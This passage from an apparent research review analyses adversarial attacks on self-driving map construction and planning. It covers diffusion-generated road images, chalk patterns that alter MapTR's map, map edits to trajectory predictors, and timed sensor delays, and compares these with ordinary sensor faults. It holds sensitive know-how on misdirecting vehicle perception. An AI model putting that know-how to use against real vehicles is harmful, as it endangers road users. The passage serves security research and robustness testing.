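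Some of the removal effect may come from regenerating the images rather than from the search. MIRAGE regenerates every image, and the diffusion model may draw some kerbs less clearly than they appear in the original. In a small test on three scenes without text guidance, lowering the limit on δ from 0.5 to 0.08 only reduced the share of suppressed detections from 54.5% to 45.5%. Regenerating the scenes with no change to the code would show how much MapTR loses from regeneration alone. The main results compare MIRAGE only with the original images, so they can't separate the two causes. This concern applies less to injection, where raising the limit from 0.08 to 0.5 in the same test increased the effect from 12.5% to 45.8%.

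### Realism and the closed-road trial

To measure realism, Wang and colleagues asked two vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, whether each image looked realistic. They used 200 images of each kind and did not tell the models which was which.

| Images | InternVL3-8B: realistic | Gemma-4-E4B: realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Original nuScenes | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| The team's own road footage | 100% | 100% |
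| MIRAGE | 79.9% | 84.4% |
| Pixel noise | 52.0% | 28.0% |
| Roadside patch | 8.5% | 0.0% |

Both models ranked the attacks in the same order, and MIRAGE came much closer to real footage than the others. But the models rejected about one in five or six of MIRAGE's images, compared with at most one in 28 of the originals. They also often disagreed about individual images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.12 to 0.18. Wang and colleagues note that kappa is low when almost all answers are the same, but this explains less of the low kappa for the pixel noise, where one model accepted about half the images and the other about a quarter.

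The test used no human judges, so it doesn't show whether a driver would notice anything. Some of the attacks may also be impossible to reproduce physically, even if each image looks realistic. MIRAGE changes each camera's image separately and doesn't force the changes to match, so a shadow in the front view may not continue in the view beside it. A real shadow has one shape on the ground, so it would be consistent across all the cameras.

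The team tried to reproduce the effect on a closed university road. A camera on the roof of a Tesla Model 3 recorded the scene, and MIRAGE calculated one pattern for removal and one for injection. Team members then chalked the patterns' rough outlines onto the asphalt, recorded the road again and ran MapTR on the new images. The test did not use the Tesla's own driving software.

With the removal pattern, the center divider disappeared from MapTR's map, but both road boundaries, the intended targets, remained. With the injection pattern, MapTR drew a pedestrian crossing that didn't exist and a fragment of a false boundary on the right. Wang and colleagues read both results as errors in the intended direction and present the trial as a proof of concept. The trial shows that marks on the ground can alter MapTR's map, but not that MIRAGE's particular patterns were responsible, because the team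 didn't test arbitrary chalk marks for comparison. The trial also used drawn patterns, so nobody has yet reproduced one of the misleading shadows or wet surfaces from the search on a real road.

An attacker would also need a copy of the map model with its gradients. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because companies increasingly build on published designs, but they tested MIRAGE's effect on a map only on MapTR. They suggest that developers, who already have access to their own models, could use the same search to find weaknesses in them. The car's movement is another difficulty for an attacker, because MIRAGE optimizes the images from one moment, while a real pattern would have to keep working as the car approaches. In the Dirty Road Patch tests, optimizing for a single frame at least halved the success rate, even though that version allowed for small changes in the car's position.

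## How learned predictors and planners respond to a false map

Most attack results so far come from classical planners, whose written rules make them react to a false road edge. A learned model might follow the edge, ignore it or do something nobody intended. The clearest tests bypass the cameras and change only the map the model receives. Researchers have run such tests mainly on trajectory predictors, which forecast where nearby vehicles will drive, and less often on the planners that steer the car.

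### Map noise in trajectory predictors

In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues altered the maps given to four predictors. They assume the attacker has access to the server from which cars download their maps. Two of the predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, use a raster map. For each vehicle or pedestrian, the software crops the surrounding map and rotates it to match the direction of travel. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in an image, then condenses the crop into features. The other two, LaPred and PGP, use a vector map made of lane centrelines. All four combine the map with past motion. The models date from 2020 to 2022, so we can infer little about current models from the exact error figures.

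Each predictor received two seconds of past motion and forecast the next six seconds as ten candidate paths. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast positions and the real ones, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the six seconds. Both count only the best of the ten candidates. The attack searched for the map that made the sum of the two errors as large as possible, within one of these limits:

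- In a raster of 100 × 100 pixels, every pixel could change by up to 3% of the full brightness range.
- Alternatively, up to 50 pixels could flip completely, from road to no road or the reverse.
- In a vector map, each coordinate of each point could move by up to 1.0, presumably in metres.

The black-box attacks used particle-swarm optimization and, on raster maps, placed only two rectangles with sides of 1 to 6 m. The table gives average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) in metres for the nuScenes validation set.

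| Model | Map | No attack | White-box, small changes | White-box, flipped pixels | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Raster | 2.37 / 5.36 | 4.43 / 11.11 | 3.45 / 8.51 | 2.71 / 6.67 |
| AgentFormer | Raster | 1.45 / 2.86 | 2.59 / 6.10 | 2.31 / 5.26 | 1.70 / 3.73 |
| PGP | Vector | 0.94 / 1.55 | 1.61 / 3.58 | – | 1.26 / 2.92 |
| LaPred | Vector | 1.22 / 2.24 | 1.73 / 3.91 | – | 1.41 / 2.93 |

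Zheng and colleagues write in their abstract that the attacks raise prediction errors by 29–110%. The 29% is the increase in LaPred's average displacement error (ADE) and the 110% is the increase in PGP's final displacement error (FDE), each averaged over attack types. Individual results range from 14% to 131%. The black-box attacks raised ADE by 14–34% and added 0.7 to 1.4 m to the error after six seconds.

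LaPred was the hardest to disturb. Zheng and colleagues suspected that its first layer, which blends neighbouring points along a lane, made it robust, so they removed the layer and retrained the model. In a test on only ten scenarios, the white-box attack raised ADE by 55% with the layer and by 108% without it. Blending cancels out points that jump from side to side, so much of the damage probably came from jagged lanes. A lane that bends smoothly, or a whole map that shifts sideways, would pass through the layer almost unchanged. Similarly, a filter that deletes specks removed nearly all of the damage to the two raster models.

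The attack also requires more knowledge than someone editing a map on a server would have. It computes a separate false map for every road user at every moment, and it measures success against the path the road user later took. An attacker preparing a false junction in advance doesn't know which cars will be there, how they will have moved in the previous two seconds or where they will go next. Two cars side by side might also need different versions of the same piece of road. The results are therefore best read as an upper estimate for changes of this size, not for larger and more coherent false roads.

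The predictors that Bahari and colleagues tested with smoothly bent roads often kept to a vehicle's past path, so they reacted too little to a change in the map. This is almost the opposite of the weakness in the other set of predictors, which reacted too much.

These results need not conflict, though they come from different models. A network can react strongly to patterns that no real map contains, because it never learned to ignore them, and still give too little weight to a realistic bend that contradicts a vehicle's past motion. An attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the false road that is hardest to detect by its shape may also change a forecast least.

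### The map against past motion

How much a predictor depends on its map at all was the question for Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*. They disturbed each input of Trajectron++ and AgentFormer in turn, by half of that input's range in the data: 40 m for positions, 15 m/s for velocities and half the brightness range for map pixels. The sensitivity to an input is the relative increase in the forecast's error:

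c = (ADE after − ADE before) / ADE before

In Trajectron++, disturbing the past motion raised the error about 200 times as much as disturbing the map did, and in AgentFormer over 600 times as much. Nearly all of the effect of disturbing past motion came from the most recent position and velocity.

These ratios mostly reflect how the models assemble their output, so they are not proof that the map hardly matters. Trajectron++ forecasts how a vehicle will steer and accelerate, then calculates its path from the current position and velocity. AgentFormer forecasts positions relative to the current one, then adds the current one back. If the current position is wrong by 40 m, the whole forecast is wrong by about 40 m, whatever the network has learned. If the forecast was previously 1.34 m off, this alone increases the error by roughly 2,900%.

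When Gibson and colleagues kept the starting state in Trajectron++'s final calculation correct, the results changed greatly, with a median increase of 85.5% for the map and 83.4% for past motion. The comparison is still loose, since nobody can say how many metres of position error equal half the brightness range of a pixel. But it doesn't support the idea that this predictor ignores its map.

Much smaller changes to the map also increased the error. A change of 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the median error by 17.8% in Trajectron++ and 17.3% in AgentFormer. A change of 0.1 raised it by 162% and 112%, respectively. In two examples the team picked from the most sensitive quarter of cases, a change of 0.025 raised the error from 1.34 m to 4.79 m in Trajectron++ and from 0.10 m to 1.04 m in AgentFormer. AgentFormer's error rose by a larger percentage (974%) but by less than a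 metre.

Trajectron++ considers several possible manoeuvres and gives each a probability. As Zheng and colleagues made larger changes to the map, the most probable manoeuvre often switched. This happened far less when they disturbed the past motion. A switch from turning left to driving straight on would explain how a faint change to the map can produce an error of several metres. In one similar example from their work, Trajectron++ correctly forecast a left turn from the true map but forecast a wrong direction from the altered one.

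Neither study tested the errors that GPS spoofing causes. Gibson and colleagues left out rotations and small shifts of the map because they considered convolutional networks insensitive to them. This is doubtful for a predictor, because even if the network can recognize a lane line wherever it appears, its forecast depends on where the lane lies relative to the vehicle. Ordinary convolution is also sensitive to rotation. The team trained both models on a small subset of nuScenes, so fully trained versions might be more robust, or at least respond differently.

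### From a wrong forecast to a sudden stop

Gibson and colleagues tested whether a wrong forecast changes the planner's decision in one recorded scene, in which the self-driving car follows another vehicle at about 17.6 m/s. Their planner chooses positions as close as possible to a goal, while staying on the road and at least 15 m from where Trajectron++ predicts the other vehicle will be. With the true map, Trajectron++ predicted that the vehicle ahead would keep moving, and the planner had the car follow it. With an altered map, the predicted positions bunched together and the planner planned a stop.

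The false map affected the planner only through the forecast and did not alter the planner's separate rule for staying on the road. A car that checks its own path against a trustworthy map could therefore still brake unnecessarily if its predictor uses a corrupted one.

However, the attack changed pixels by 20 units on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 800 times the change in the examples above. No valid map image could contain such values, and a simple range check would reject them. The forecast error rose from 1.97 m to 26.52 m, far more than in any average that Zheng and colleagues report. The scene demonstrates that a bad enough forecast can stop a car, but it doesn't establish that a subtle map edit can make a forecast that bad.

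The planned stop is also physically impossible. The planner has no limit on braking, so its plan keeps the car at the same point from one step to the next. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car at 17.6 m/s needs about 23 m to stop. A real controller would respond to the plan by braking hard, which is still dangerous for a driver following close behind. Setting the most recent velocity to zero had the same effect on the plan, so an attacker with access to that input wouldn't need a false map.

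### VAD's planned path under camera attacks

Tests on the end-to-end model VAD come closer to showing how a learned planner responds, because VAD plans the car's own path. However, VAD takes camera images as input rather than a finished map, and both tests disturbed those images.

Lou and colleagues report that their roadside attacks lowered the mAP of VAD's map from 50.8% to 19.4% and raised the average distance between the planned and recorded paths from 0.77 m to 3.71 m. The largest fall in boundary AP for MapTR was 9.9 points, so a fall of over 30 points in VAD's mAP suggests that the interference disrupted its view of the scene in general, rather than just replacing one road edge with a false one.

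Wang and colleagues tested VAD on images they had prepared to attack MapTR, without using VAD's internals. They measured how far VAD's planned path moved from the one it had planned on the original images.

| Objective | Attack | Change in MapTR's boundary detections | Average shift of VAD's path | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Pixel noise | −72% | 0.460 m | 0.764 m |
| Removal | Roadside patch | −19% | 0.464 m | 0.777 m |
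| Removal | MIRAGE | −58% | 0.538 m | 0.888 m |
| Injection | Pixel noise | −20% | 0.435 m | 0.723 m |
| Injection | Roadside patch | −1% | 0.442 m | 0.738 m |
| Injection | MIRAGE | +21% | 0.454 m | 0.714 m |

The damage to MapTR's map varies enormously from row to row, but the shift in VAD's path barely varies. In the injection test, the patch left MapTR's boundary count almost unchanged but moved VAD's path by 0.44 m, nearly as much as MIRAGE did. If false boundaries caused the shift, the patch should have moved the path much less. VAD's own map may have changed differently from MapTR's, but the study doesn't report it.

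A simpler explanation is that VAD's path moves by about half a metre whenever something disturbs its images. The study has no comparison that could rule this out, such as harmless noise, a random-pattern patch, or images the diffusion model regenerated without an attack. Even random jitter would produce a positive average, because distance from the original path can't be negative.

Wang and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence that their attack, MIRAGE, transfers to end-to-end models. For removal, MIRAGE shifted the path 0.07 to 0.08 m more than the other attacks did. For injection, the attacks differed by 0.02 m or less, and MIRAGE's maximum shift was the smallest. Wang and colleagues suggest that VAD resists part of the attack because it uses several successive frames.

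The direction of the shift also matters, but the measurements don't include it. A car with 0.8 m of room on each side would cross its lane line if it shifted 0.888 m sideways. If it shifted the same distance along the road at 10 m/s, it would only arrive about a tenth of a second early or late.

Lou and colleagues measured distance from the recorded path, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the table. But if the average error rose from 0.77 m to 3.71 m on the same frames, the attack must have moved the planned path by at least 2.94 m on average, more than five times the shift that MIRAGE caused. The choice of scenes may account for some of the difference, since Lou and colleagues look for forks and merges, where a wrong direction quickly leads to a large error.

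### Separating the map from the images

Neither study shows that the false map caused the false path, because the altered images also affect planning directly. VAD's planner uses internal features that the model computes from the images, including features of other vehicles, rather than the finished map lines.

An experiment could isolate the map's influence by exchanging features between runs. Let p(I, M) be the planned path when M stands for the features of the map elements and I for everything else that the planning part receives. Each can come from the clean images (c) or from the attacked ones (a). Running the model on both sets of images gives p(c, c) and p(a, a). Two more runs combine features from both:

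effect of the map alone = p(c, a) − p(c, c)

effect of everything else = p(a, c) − p(c, c)

Suppose the full attack moves the end of the path 1.0 m to the right. If the attacked map features alone move it 0.2 m, and everything else the attack changes moves it 0.7 m on its own, the remaining 0.1 m comes from the two acting together. The false map would then be a minor cause of the shift, even if it looked very wrong.

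The swap has to include the internal map features, because replacing only the finished lines wouldn't change the plan. But those features may carry traces of glare or noise as well as the shape of the road. To test the shape alone, researchers could take the features from clean images of a real road with the false shape, such as a straight road without a junction. They would also need a control for the swap itself, since the training data didn't include mismatched features. Swapping map features between two undisturbed frames of similar scenes would show how much the mismatch alone moves the path.

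Wang and colleagues also propose running MIRAGE's search directly on an end-to-end driving model instead of a map model. This would probably find more dangerous images, but it would reveal even less about the map, because the search would use whichever features moved the path most easily.

### Policies that steer by the route

Policies such as Roach and CaRL avoid this problem because their BEV map is an explicit input, so a researcher can move the road edges without changing any other channel. The limited evidence suggests that some of these policies would barely respond to the change.

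An earlier version of CaRL showed the policy the complete route as a band along one lane. The reward allowed the policy to leave that lane, but it mostly stayed there. It also changed lanes where the route did, which led to crashes on highways. Jaeger and colleagues, who developed CaRL, concluded that the policy had "likely" learned to ignore the road and lane-marking channels and steer by the route.

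That conclusion rests on the policy's behaviour. The team doesn't report testing whether blanking or moving the road channels changed the driving. In the simulator, the route always lies on the road, so a policy that follows both looks the same as one that follows only the route. The two would drive differently only if the route and the road channels didn't match, and an attacker would create that mismatch.

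The remark also doesn't apply to the finished CaRL, because its CARLA version shows the route only inside junctions and the policy learned to choose its own lane. In an early comparison with 10 million training samples, the new input reduced the rate of vehicle collisions from 1.41 to 0.91, but the policy took more wrong turns and route completion fell from 94% to 63%. The new input also had a wider view and a lower resolution, so the route was not the only difference. With 300 million samples, route completion recovered to 82%, although missed highway exits remained one of the two main failures.

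The final version of CaRL has no route band to follow between junctions, so it has to find its lane from the road and lane channels, perhaps helped by the positions of other vehicles. The change that stopped it from following the route too closely probably also made it more vulnerable to false lanes.

PlanT, another planner in the same tests, receives no lane lines or road boundaries. Its input consists of boxes for other road users, obstacles, traffic lights and stop signs, and a series of boxes for the route. Jaeger and colleagues retrained it to imitate the rule-based PDM-Lite, and it scored only two points less than CaRL. A false road edge can't affect such a planner unless the same edit also displaces the route.

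The table shows what this implies for an attacker. The last column is inferred from the policies' inputs, because none of the studies discussed here tested any of these policies this way.

| Planner | Inputs that show the road's shape | Layer most likely to misdirect it |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | Road, lane lines and the full route | Route |
| CaRL in CARLA | Road and lane lines, with the route only inside junctions | Lanes between junctions, route inside them |
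| CaRL in nuPlan | Road, lane lines and broad areas that mark the route | Unclear |
| PlanT | Route boxes | Route |

The missing test would be easy to run. CARLA's software draws each channel separately, so a team could shift the road and lane channels by 1 m, then only the route, then all three, and let the policy drive each time. If the car's path changed only when the route was shifted, falsifying a road edge would matter little for that policy. An attack on a stored map might still work, because it can displace the route as well.

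### The car's own motion

A planner can also rely on the car's own speed and steering. CaRL, for instance, receives its current speed and its last steering, throttle and brake commands. In an open-loop test, a planner can look robust to a false map because it relies on these inputs and makes little use of the map.

An extreme case is a planner that ignores the map and continues at the current speed and rate of turn. Its plan is right on a straight road and in the middle of a steady bend. It fails only where the road starts or stops bending, which is a small share of most recorded drives. A false map would have no effect on it in an open-loop attack. If this planner drove the car, it would miss the first bend. If that bend had a radius of 50 m, the car would be about 10 m off the road's course after 30 m.

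An open-loop study of false maps therefore needs to report results for the start of turns separately and check that the planner responds to changes in the true map. If the planned path doesn't change when a real road bends, an unchanged path under a false bend isn't evidence that the planner resists spoofing.

Imitation-trained planners may also cope worse than simulator-trained ones when a situation departs from recorded driving. In Jaeger and colleagues' closed-loop nuPlan tests, PlanTF's score fell from 84.6 to 76.1 and Diffusion Planner's from 89.6 to 82.7 when the surrounding vehicles reacted to the car instead of replaying a recording. CaRL, which learned by driving in the simulator, fell only from 91.3 to 90.6. A false map could also push a car into unfamiliar situations, such as being half a metre off centre and pointing slightly the wrong way, but the nuPlan tests used correct maps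 and don't show how well either kind of planner would recover.

### Planners that score candidate paths

Some planners generate several paths and then choose one by a score. PLUTO, for example, proposes paths with a learned model, and in the version that Jaeger and colleagues tested, the rule-based scoring of PDM-Closed helps to choose among them. PDM-Closed simulates each candidate and scores it in a similar way to the nuPlan benchmark:

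score = (product of the penalties) × (weighted average of the other scores)

The benchmark takes a weighted average of the time to a possible collision, route completion, speed and comfort. It multiplies this average by penalties for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress, so a penalty value of zero makes the whole score zero.

This arrangement could make the system respond to a false edge that the learned model alone would ignore. Suppose the learned part proposes one path along the real lane and another along a false lane that bends to the right. The real path crosses the false road edge, so it leaves the mapped drivable area and scores zero. The path along the false lane breaks no rule in the false map and might score 0.9. The planner then picks that path, even if the learned part rated the real one higher.

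A false line right across the road could give every candidate path a score of zero, so the outcome would depend on what the planner does when it has no acceptable path. PDM-Closed builds its own candidates by following the mapped centreline at several sideways offsets, so shifting the whole map shifts both the candidates and the rules for judging them. The candidate that normally scores best still scores well, and following it takes the car off-centre by the size of the shift. The collision penalty could still reject a path into the oncoming lane when the car detects a vehicle there.

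## How spoofed geometry differs from sensor faults

Even without an attacker, a dirty lens, a loose camera mount or a late data packet can make a road edge appear in the wrong place on the map. Engineers already test for such faults. A car that copes with them may also cope with a spoofed road edge, depending on how closely the accidental errors resemble deliberate ones.

### The marks that faults leave on a map

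ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also counts outside conditions, such as fog, that spoil the data from a working sensor. It sorts camera, lidar and radar faults into five categories by cause and describes how each fault affects the sensor's data, but not how it affects a BEV map. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from how such maps are made.

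| Category | Examples | Effect on the data | Likely mark on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Loose connector, worn lidar scanner, weak laser | Lost frames, narrower view, shorter range | A missing sector, or no road beyond a certain distance |
| Environmental | Rain, fog, mud, low sun, wet asphalt | Low contrast, blind spots, no laser returns from the ground | Ragged or broken edges |
| Calibration | A mount shifted by vibration, drift caused by heat | Correct measurements placed at the wrong angle or position | Rotated or displaced lines |
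| Software | Wrong timestamps, lost packets, a crashed driver program | Old, misordered or missing frames | Stale content, or a gap |
| Synergistic (several causes at once) | A worn scanner in fog, a misaligned sensor in fog | Irregular blind spots, sensors that no longer line up | Gaps that move, or doubled lines |

Radar faults probably matter least for road geometry. Radar can't detect painted lines, and a typical error is a ghost target, an echo reflected off a wall or barrier that appears in the object layers as another vehicle.

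Stale content is easy to overlook. At 10 m/s, a map that is 0.2 s old shows everything 2 m further ahead than it really is, but lane lines look the same on a straight road or in the middle of a steady bend. The error appears where the road changes, such as at a junction. A delay can therefore have the same effect as an attack that moves a turn.

The type of map software also affects what a fault looks like in the map. Software that projects camera pixels onto the ground leaves a gap where mud covers the lens. A model such as MapTR may instead draw a continuous line through the hidden area, as it does under roadside glare, leaving no visible sign of the fault in the map.

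Possenti and colleagues also published software that adds simulated faults to recorded data. It has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), with four levels of severity. It can make a fault permanent or limit it to a burst of frames, and it labels every affected frame. The team illustrated the faults on recorded drives but did not run a map model or a planner on the results. They note that public data sets for difficult driving conditions cover mostly weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. A model can therefore do well on the usual tests without having processed images from a misaligned camera.

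### Ordinary errors in maps built on board

In *Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?*, Hao, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested 31 map models on MapBench, a benchmark that applies 29 kinds of simulated corruption to camera and lidar data. They found large losses of accuracy in bad weather and after sensor failures. These scores show how much of the map is wrong but not in what way. Average precision counts a missed boundary and one drawn 2 m too far to the right as the same failure to find the real boundary, although a planner may respond to them very differently.

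A test with a real vehicle shows that even a poor map can be usable. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in CARLA and then used it to drive a full-size Ford van. In the simulator, the policy received a perfect BEV map of 192 × 192 pixels with 14 channels. On the van, software built the same kind of map from one front camera by labelling the pixels of each image and projecting those that showed the road onto a flat ground plane.

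Such a projection is sensitive to small movements of the vehicle. A camera 2 m above the ground sees a point 30 m ahead 3.8° below the horizon. If the nose dips by 1° under braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the point appears only 2.8° below the horizon, and the software places it nearly 41 m away.

Huang and colleagues compared the road layer of the reconstructed map with the true road and measured an overlap of 0.35 and a precision of 0.42, so 58% of the ground marked as road wasn't road. If the overlap is the shared area divided by the total area that either map marks as road, the two figures imply that the reconstructed map contained about 68% of the real road.

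The spoofed map in the earlier example, in which both road edges drift to the right by 1 m at a distance of 30 m, would score far better on overlap and precision than the map the van used, even though it would take the car across its lane line. If the road in Roach's map is straight, 7 m wide and as long as the view, it covers 6,720 pixels. The drift removes 375 of them on one side and adds 375 on the other, so the overlap is 6,345 / 7,095, or 0.89, and the precision is 0.94.

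The van nevertheless followed another car, avoided obstacles and stopped at stop signs, but this doesn't show that a poor road layer is harmless. Huang and colleagues had adapted the policy to the reconstructed maps with further training in the simulator. The policy also received route points from a GPS-based provider, and it may have steered by those and hardly used the road layer, as some of the policies in the previous section probably do.

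### Five properties that separate faults from spoofing

The pattern of the error might distinguish an attack from a fault even if the amount doesn't. The table compares a typical fault with a well-made attack.

| Property | Typical sensor fault | Spoofed geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the error | Unrelated to where the danger lies | Towards a kerb, an oncoming lane or a needless stop |
| Spatial coherence | Often patchy or scattered | A continuous road that a car could drive |
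| Agreement between layers | Affects everything the sensor observes | Can move one line and leave the rest in place |
| Timing | Unrelated to the traffic and the road | Begins where or when the car is vulnerable |
| Dependence on the planner's weaknesses | None | The attacker can search for them |

Direction matters because an error of a given size is dangerous only on one side. A fault that shifts the map by 1 m may send the car towards a wide, empty shoulder, whereas an attacker picks the side with oncoming traffic. Random errors also tend to cancel out. If each of the 20 points of a road edge is off by an independent random amount, typically 0.5 m, the edge's average position is off by only about 0.5/√20, or 0.11 m. If all 20 points are off by 0.5 m to the same side, the average is off by the full 0.5 m.

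A simple filter shows the effect of coherence. The drift changes about 750 pixels in the road channel of Roach's map, or 2%. Suppose a fault flips the same number of pixels at random. A 3 × 3 majority filter then gives each pixel the value that most of the nine pixels in the square around it have. Away from the edges of the road, a pixel stays wrong only if at least five of the nine have flipped. With 2% of pixels flipped, the probability is about

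126 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁷,

which amounts to one wrong pixel in roughly every 70 maps. Next to a road edge, three of the nine pixels already belong to the other side, so two flips are enough. About four pixels along the two edges of a straight road would remain wrong, each of them moving the edge by 20 cm over a length of 20 cm. The drifted edges, however, pass through the filter without a single change. Each of them is a series of straight runs about 30 pixels long with steps of one pixel in between, and a majority filter preserves both the runs and the steps.

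Coherence doesn't distinguish the drift from a calibration fault, though. If the front camera points 1.9° away from its calibrated direction, the road edges also shift by 1 m at a distance of 30 m and stay just as smooth. But the misalignment also shifts every vehicle and pedestrian that the camera adds to the map's other layers, so a car 30 m ahead appears 1 m to the side and still seems to be in the middle of its lane. Lidar would show that car in its true position, 1 m from where the camera places it. Spoofing shifts only the boundary, so the camera and lidar positions still match, but the car appears to be driving 1 m off centre.

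In a system with several cameras, another sign of a misaligned camera might be a break in the road edge where its view meets its neighbour's, but this break is very small close to the car. If the front camera covers 35° to each side, a lane edge 1.75 m from the car's centre line enters its view 2.5 m ahead of the camera. At that distance, a rotation of 1.9° moves the edge by 8 cm, less than half a pixel in Roach's map.

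Sensor faults usually occur at random times. Suppose a car passes a fork where a false edge would be dangerous once every ten minutes, and the danger lasts for 3 s. A 2 s fault overlaps with the danger only if it starts within a 5 s window of those 600 s, which has a probability of about 0.8%. An attacker's lamp beside the fork affects every car that passes while it is on. In the GPS spoofing attack FusionRipper, the attacker also chooses the timing, but does so by waiting until the car's position filter is vulnerable rather than by picking a location.

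All five properties have exceptions. On clear evenings, the low sun can blind cameras at the same west-facing junction at the same time of day, much as an attacker's lamp would. A misaligned camera produces an error in one constant direction. Real attacks are also less precise than direct edits to a map. The roadside light that Lou and colleagues used to move road boundaries also damaged the lane dividers, and a false GPS position moves every stored layer at once. The properties are therefore tendencies, and a single wrong map may not have enough of them to identify its cause.

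### Random and chosen disturbances

The fifth property, dependence on the planner's weaknesses, is the hardest to see in a map, but researchers can measure it by comparing random disturbances with chosen ones. A short calculation shows how different the two could be. Let a map have n pixels, and let the vector g contain the sensitivity of the planner's steering to each of them. A small change e then alters the steering by about g · e. If the total size of the change is limited to ‖e‖ = ε, the most harmful choice alters the steering by

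ε‖g‖,

while a change in a random direction typically alters it by

ε‖g‖ / √n.

Roach's map channel has 36,864 pixels, so the chosen change is 192 times as effective as random pixel noise. Tests that use random noise can therefore miss almost all of a pixel attack's effect.

The gap between random and worst-case edits is much smaller when the edits are geometric, because geometric edits have few parameters. If an attacker can only shift and rotate the road, n is 2, and a random edit typically has 71% of the effect of the worst one. This fits the roadside tests, in which trying random lamp positions and keeping the best already caused much of the damage. So randomly shifted and rotated roads would be a far better test for geometry spoofing than random noise. The calculation holds only if the changes are small and the planner responds roughly in proportion to them, and it doesn't account for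 the attacker choosing where and when to attack.

Two sets of driving experiments compare random and chosen disturbances directly, although neither alters a map. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) simulated four connected vehicles merging onto a highway. Each vehicle observes its neighbours' relative positions and speeds, and a fault changes one vehicle's observation of one neighbour. The simulator picks both vehicles at random. The size of the error is either random or chosen by a neural network trained to reduce the vehicles' total reward. The team tested three driving policies that it had trained with random faults. In the table, the value before each arrow is for random faults and the value after it is for chosen ones.

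| Policy | Reward | Collision rate | Time steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1.26 → −4.91 | 21.2% → 18.4% | 17.39 → 18.45 |
| Modified training | −0.49 → −5.56 | 14.4% → 10.6% | 17.55 → 18.90 |
| Modified training and memory of past inputs | −0.14 → −5.72 | 12.9% → 13.3% | 17.54 → 18.86 |

The chosen faults reduced the reward far more than the random ones, but they didn't cause more crashes, and for two of the policies the collision rate fell. Shi and colleagues explain that the adversary could lower the reward either by causing collisions or by slowing traffic, and a vehicle that brakes unnecessarily is less likely to hit anything. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) criticize this kind of design in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*. Because a driving policy's reward also includes efficiency and comfort, an adversary that only minimizes the reward may reduce those instead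 of causing collisions. They reward their adversary only for collisions and let it plan over many steps, because a small change in acceleration may only become dangerous later. The result of comparing random and chosen faults therefore depends on the adversary's objective.

Shi and colleagues' results also show that an effective disturbance can be specific to one policy. They tested a version of the standard policy against three adversaries that had trained alongside policies that were still learning. These adversaries reduced its reward to between −1.07 and −2.12, compared with −1.44 under random faults. A new adversary, trained against the finished policy, reduced it to −5.21. The disturbances were large, however. In a separate analysis of the policy with memory, the adversary moved a neighbour's apparent position by 9.1 m on average.

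Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, studied disturbances that contain no false data. Their driving policies receive a front-camera image and a list of numbers that includes the car's speed and the planned route points. The attack replaces one of these two inputs with the real one from ten time steps earlier, so the two no longer match in time. Ordinary synchronization software may miss the mismatch because it compares the timestamps attached to the data and cannot verify when the sensor made the measurement.

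A learned adversary selects which input to delay and when. It has access to the action the policy would normally take, but not to the policy's internals. It can attack at most 30 times in a run of up to 50 steps. Xiong and Chang compared it with random delays and with a learned attacker that adds chosen noise to the inputs. The runs used dense simulated traffic in CARLA, and the table gives the share that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement-learning methods, DARRL is designed to resist disturbed inputs, and the last policy in the table learned with guidance from a vision-language model.

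| Policy | No attack | Random delays, one input | Random delays, both inputs | Chosen noise | Chosen delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 16.8% | 35.6% |
| SAC | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| DARRL | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| Language-guided | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% | 62% |

Random delays to one input had almost no effect. PPO had 10 collisions in 250 runs with the delays and 17 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The same kind of delay at chosen moments caused a collision in more than a third of the runs. An engineer who tested the language-guided policy only with random delays would have concluded that it was immune to delays.

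The advantage of choosing the disturbance varies between policies. Chosen delays did the most damage to three of them, but DARRL was more vulnerable to noise. At least in the version that Xiong and Chang rebuilt for CARLA, it crashed nearly twice as often under noise as PPO and SAC did, despite its design. Resistance to one kind of disturbance evidently doesn't carry over to another, so a method needs testing whatever its stated purpose.

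Xiong and Chang attribute the collisions to the mismatch between the inputs, but their own comparison leaves room for doubt. When both inputs are ten steps old, they still match each other, yet randomly delaying both together caused more collisions than randomly delaying one in all four policies. The age of the data may therefore matter at least as much as the mismatch. The study doesn't include an adversary that chooses when to delay both inputs together, which would help to separate the two explanations. The closest link to road geometry is the list of route points, since delaying it gives the policy an old version of the path ahead.

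### What errors injected at the planner's input can show

Many of these experiments skip the sensors and change the information that the planner receives. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) turn this approach into a general test method in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They call any false output of the perception system a hallucination, whatever its cause, and insert it between perception and control. They compared six kinds of error in 18,356 simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights, 9,661 of which had an inserted error. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and a drift in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift in position reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but had no significant effect on collisions.

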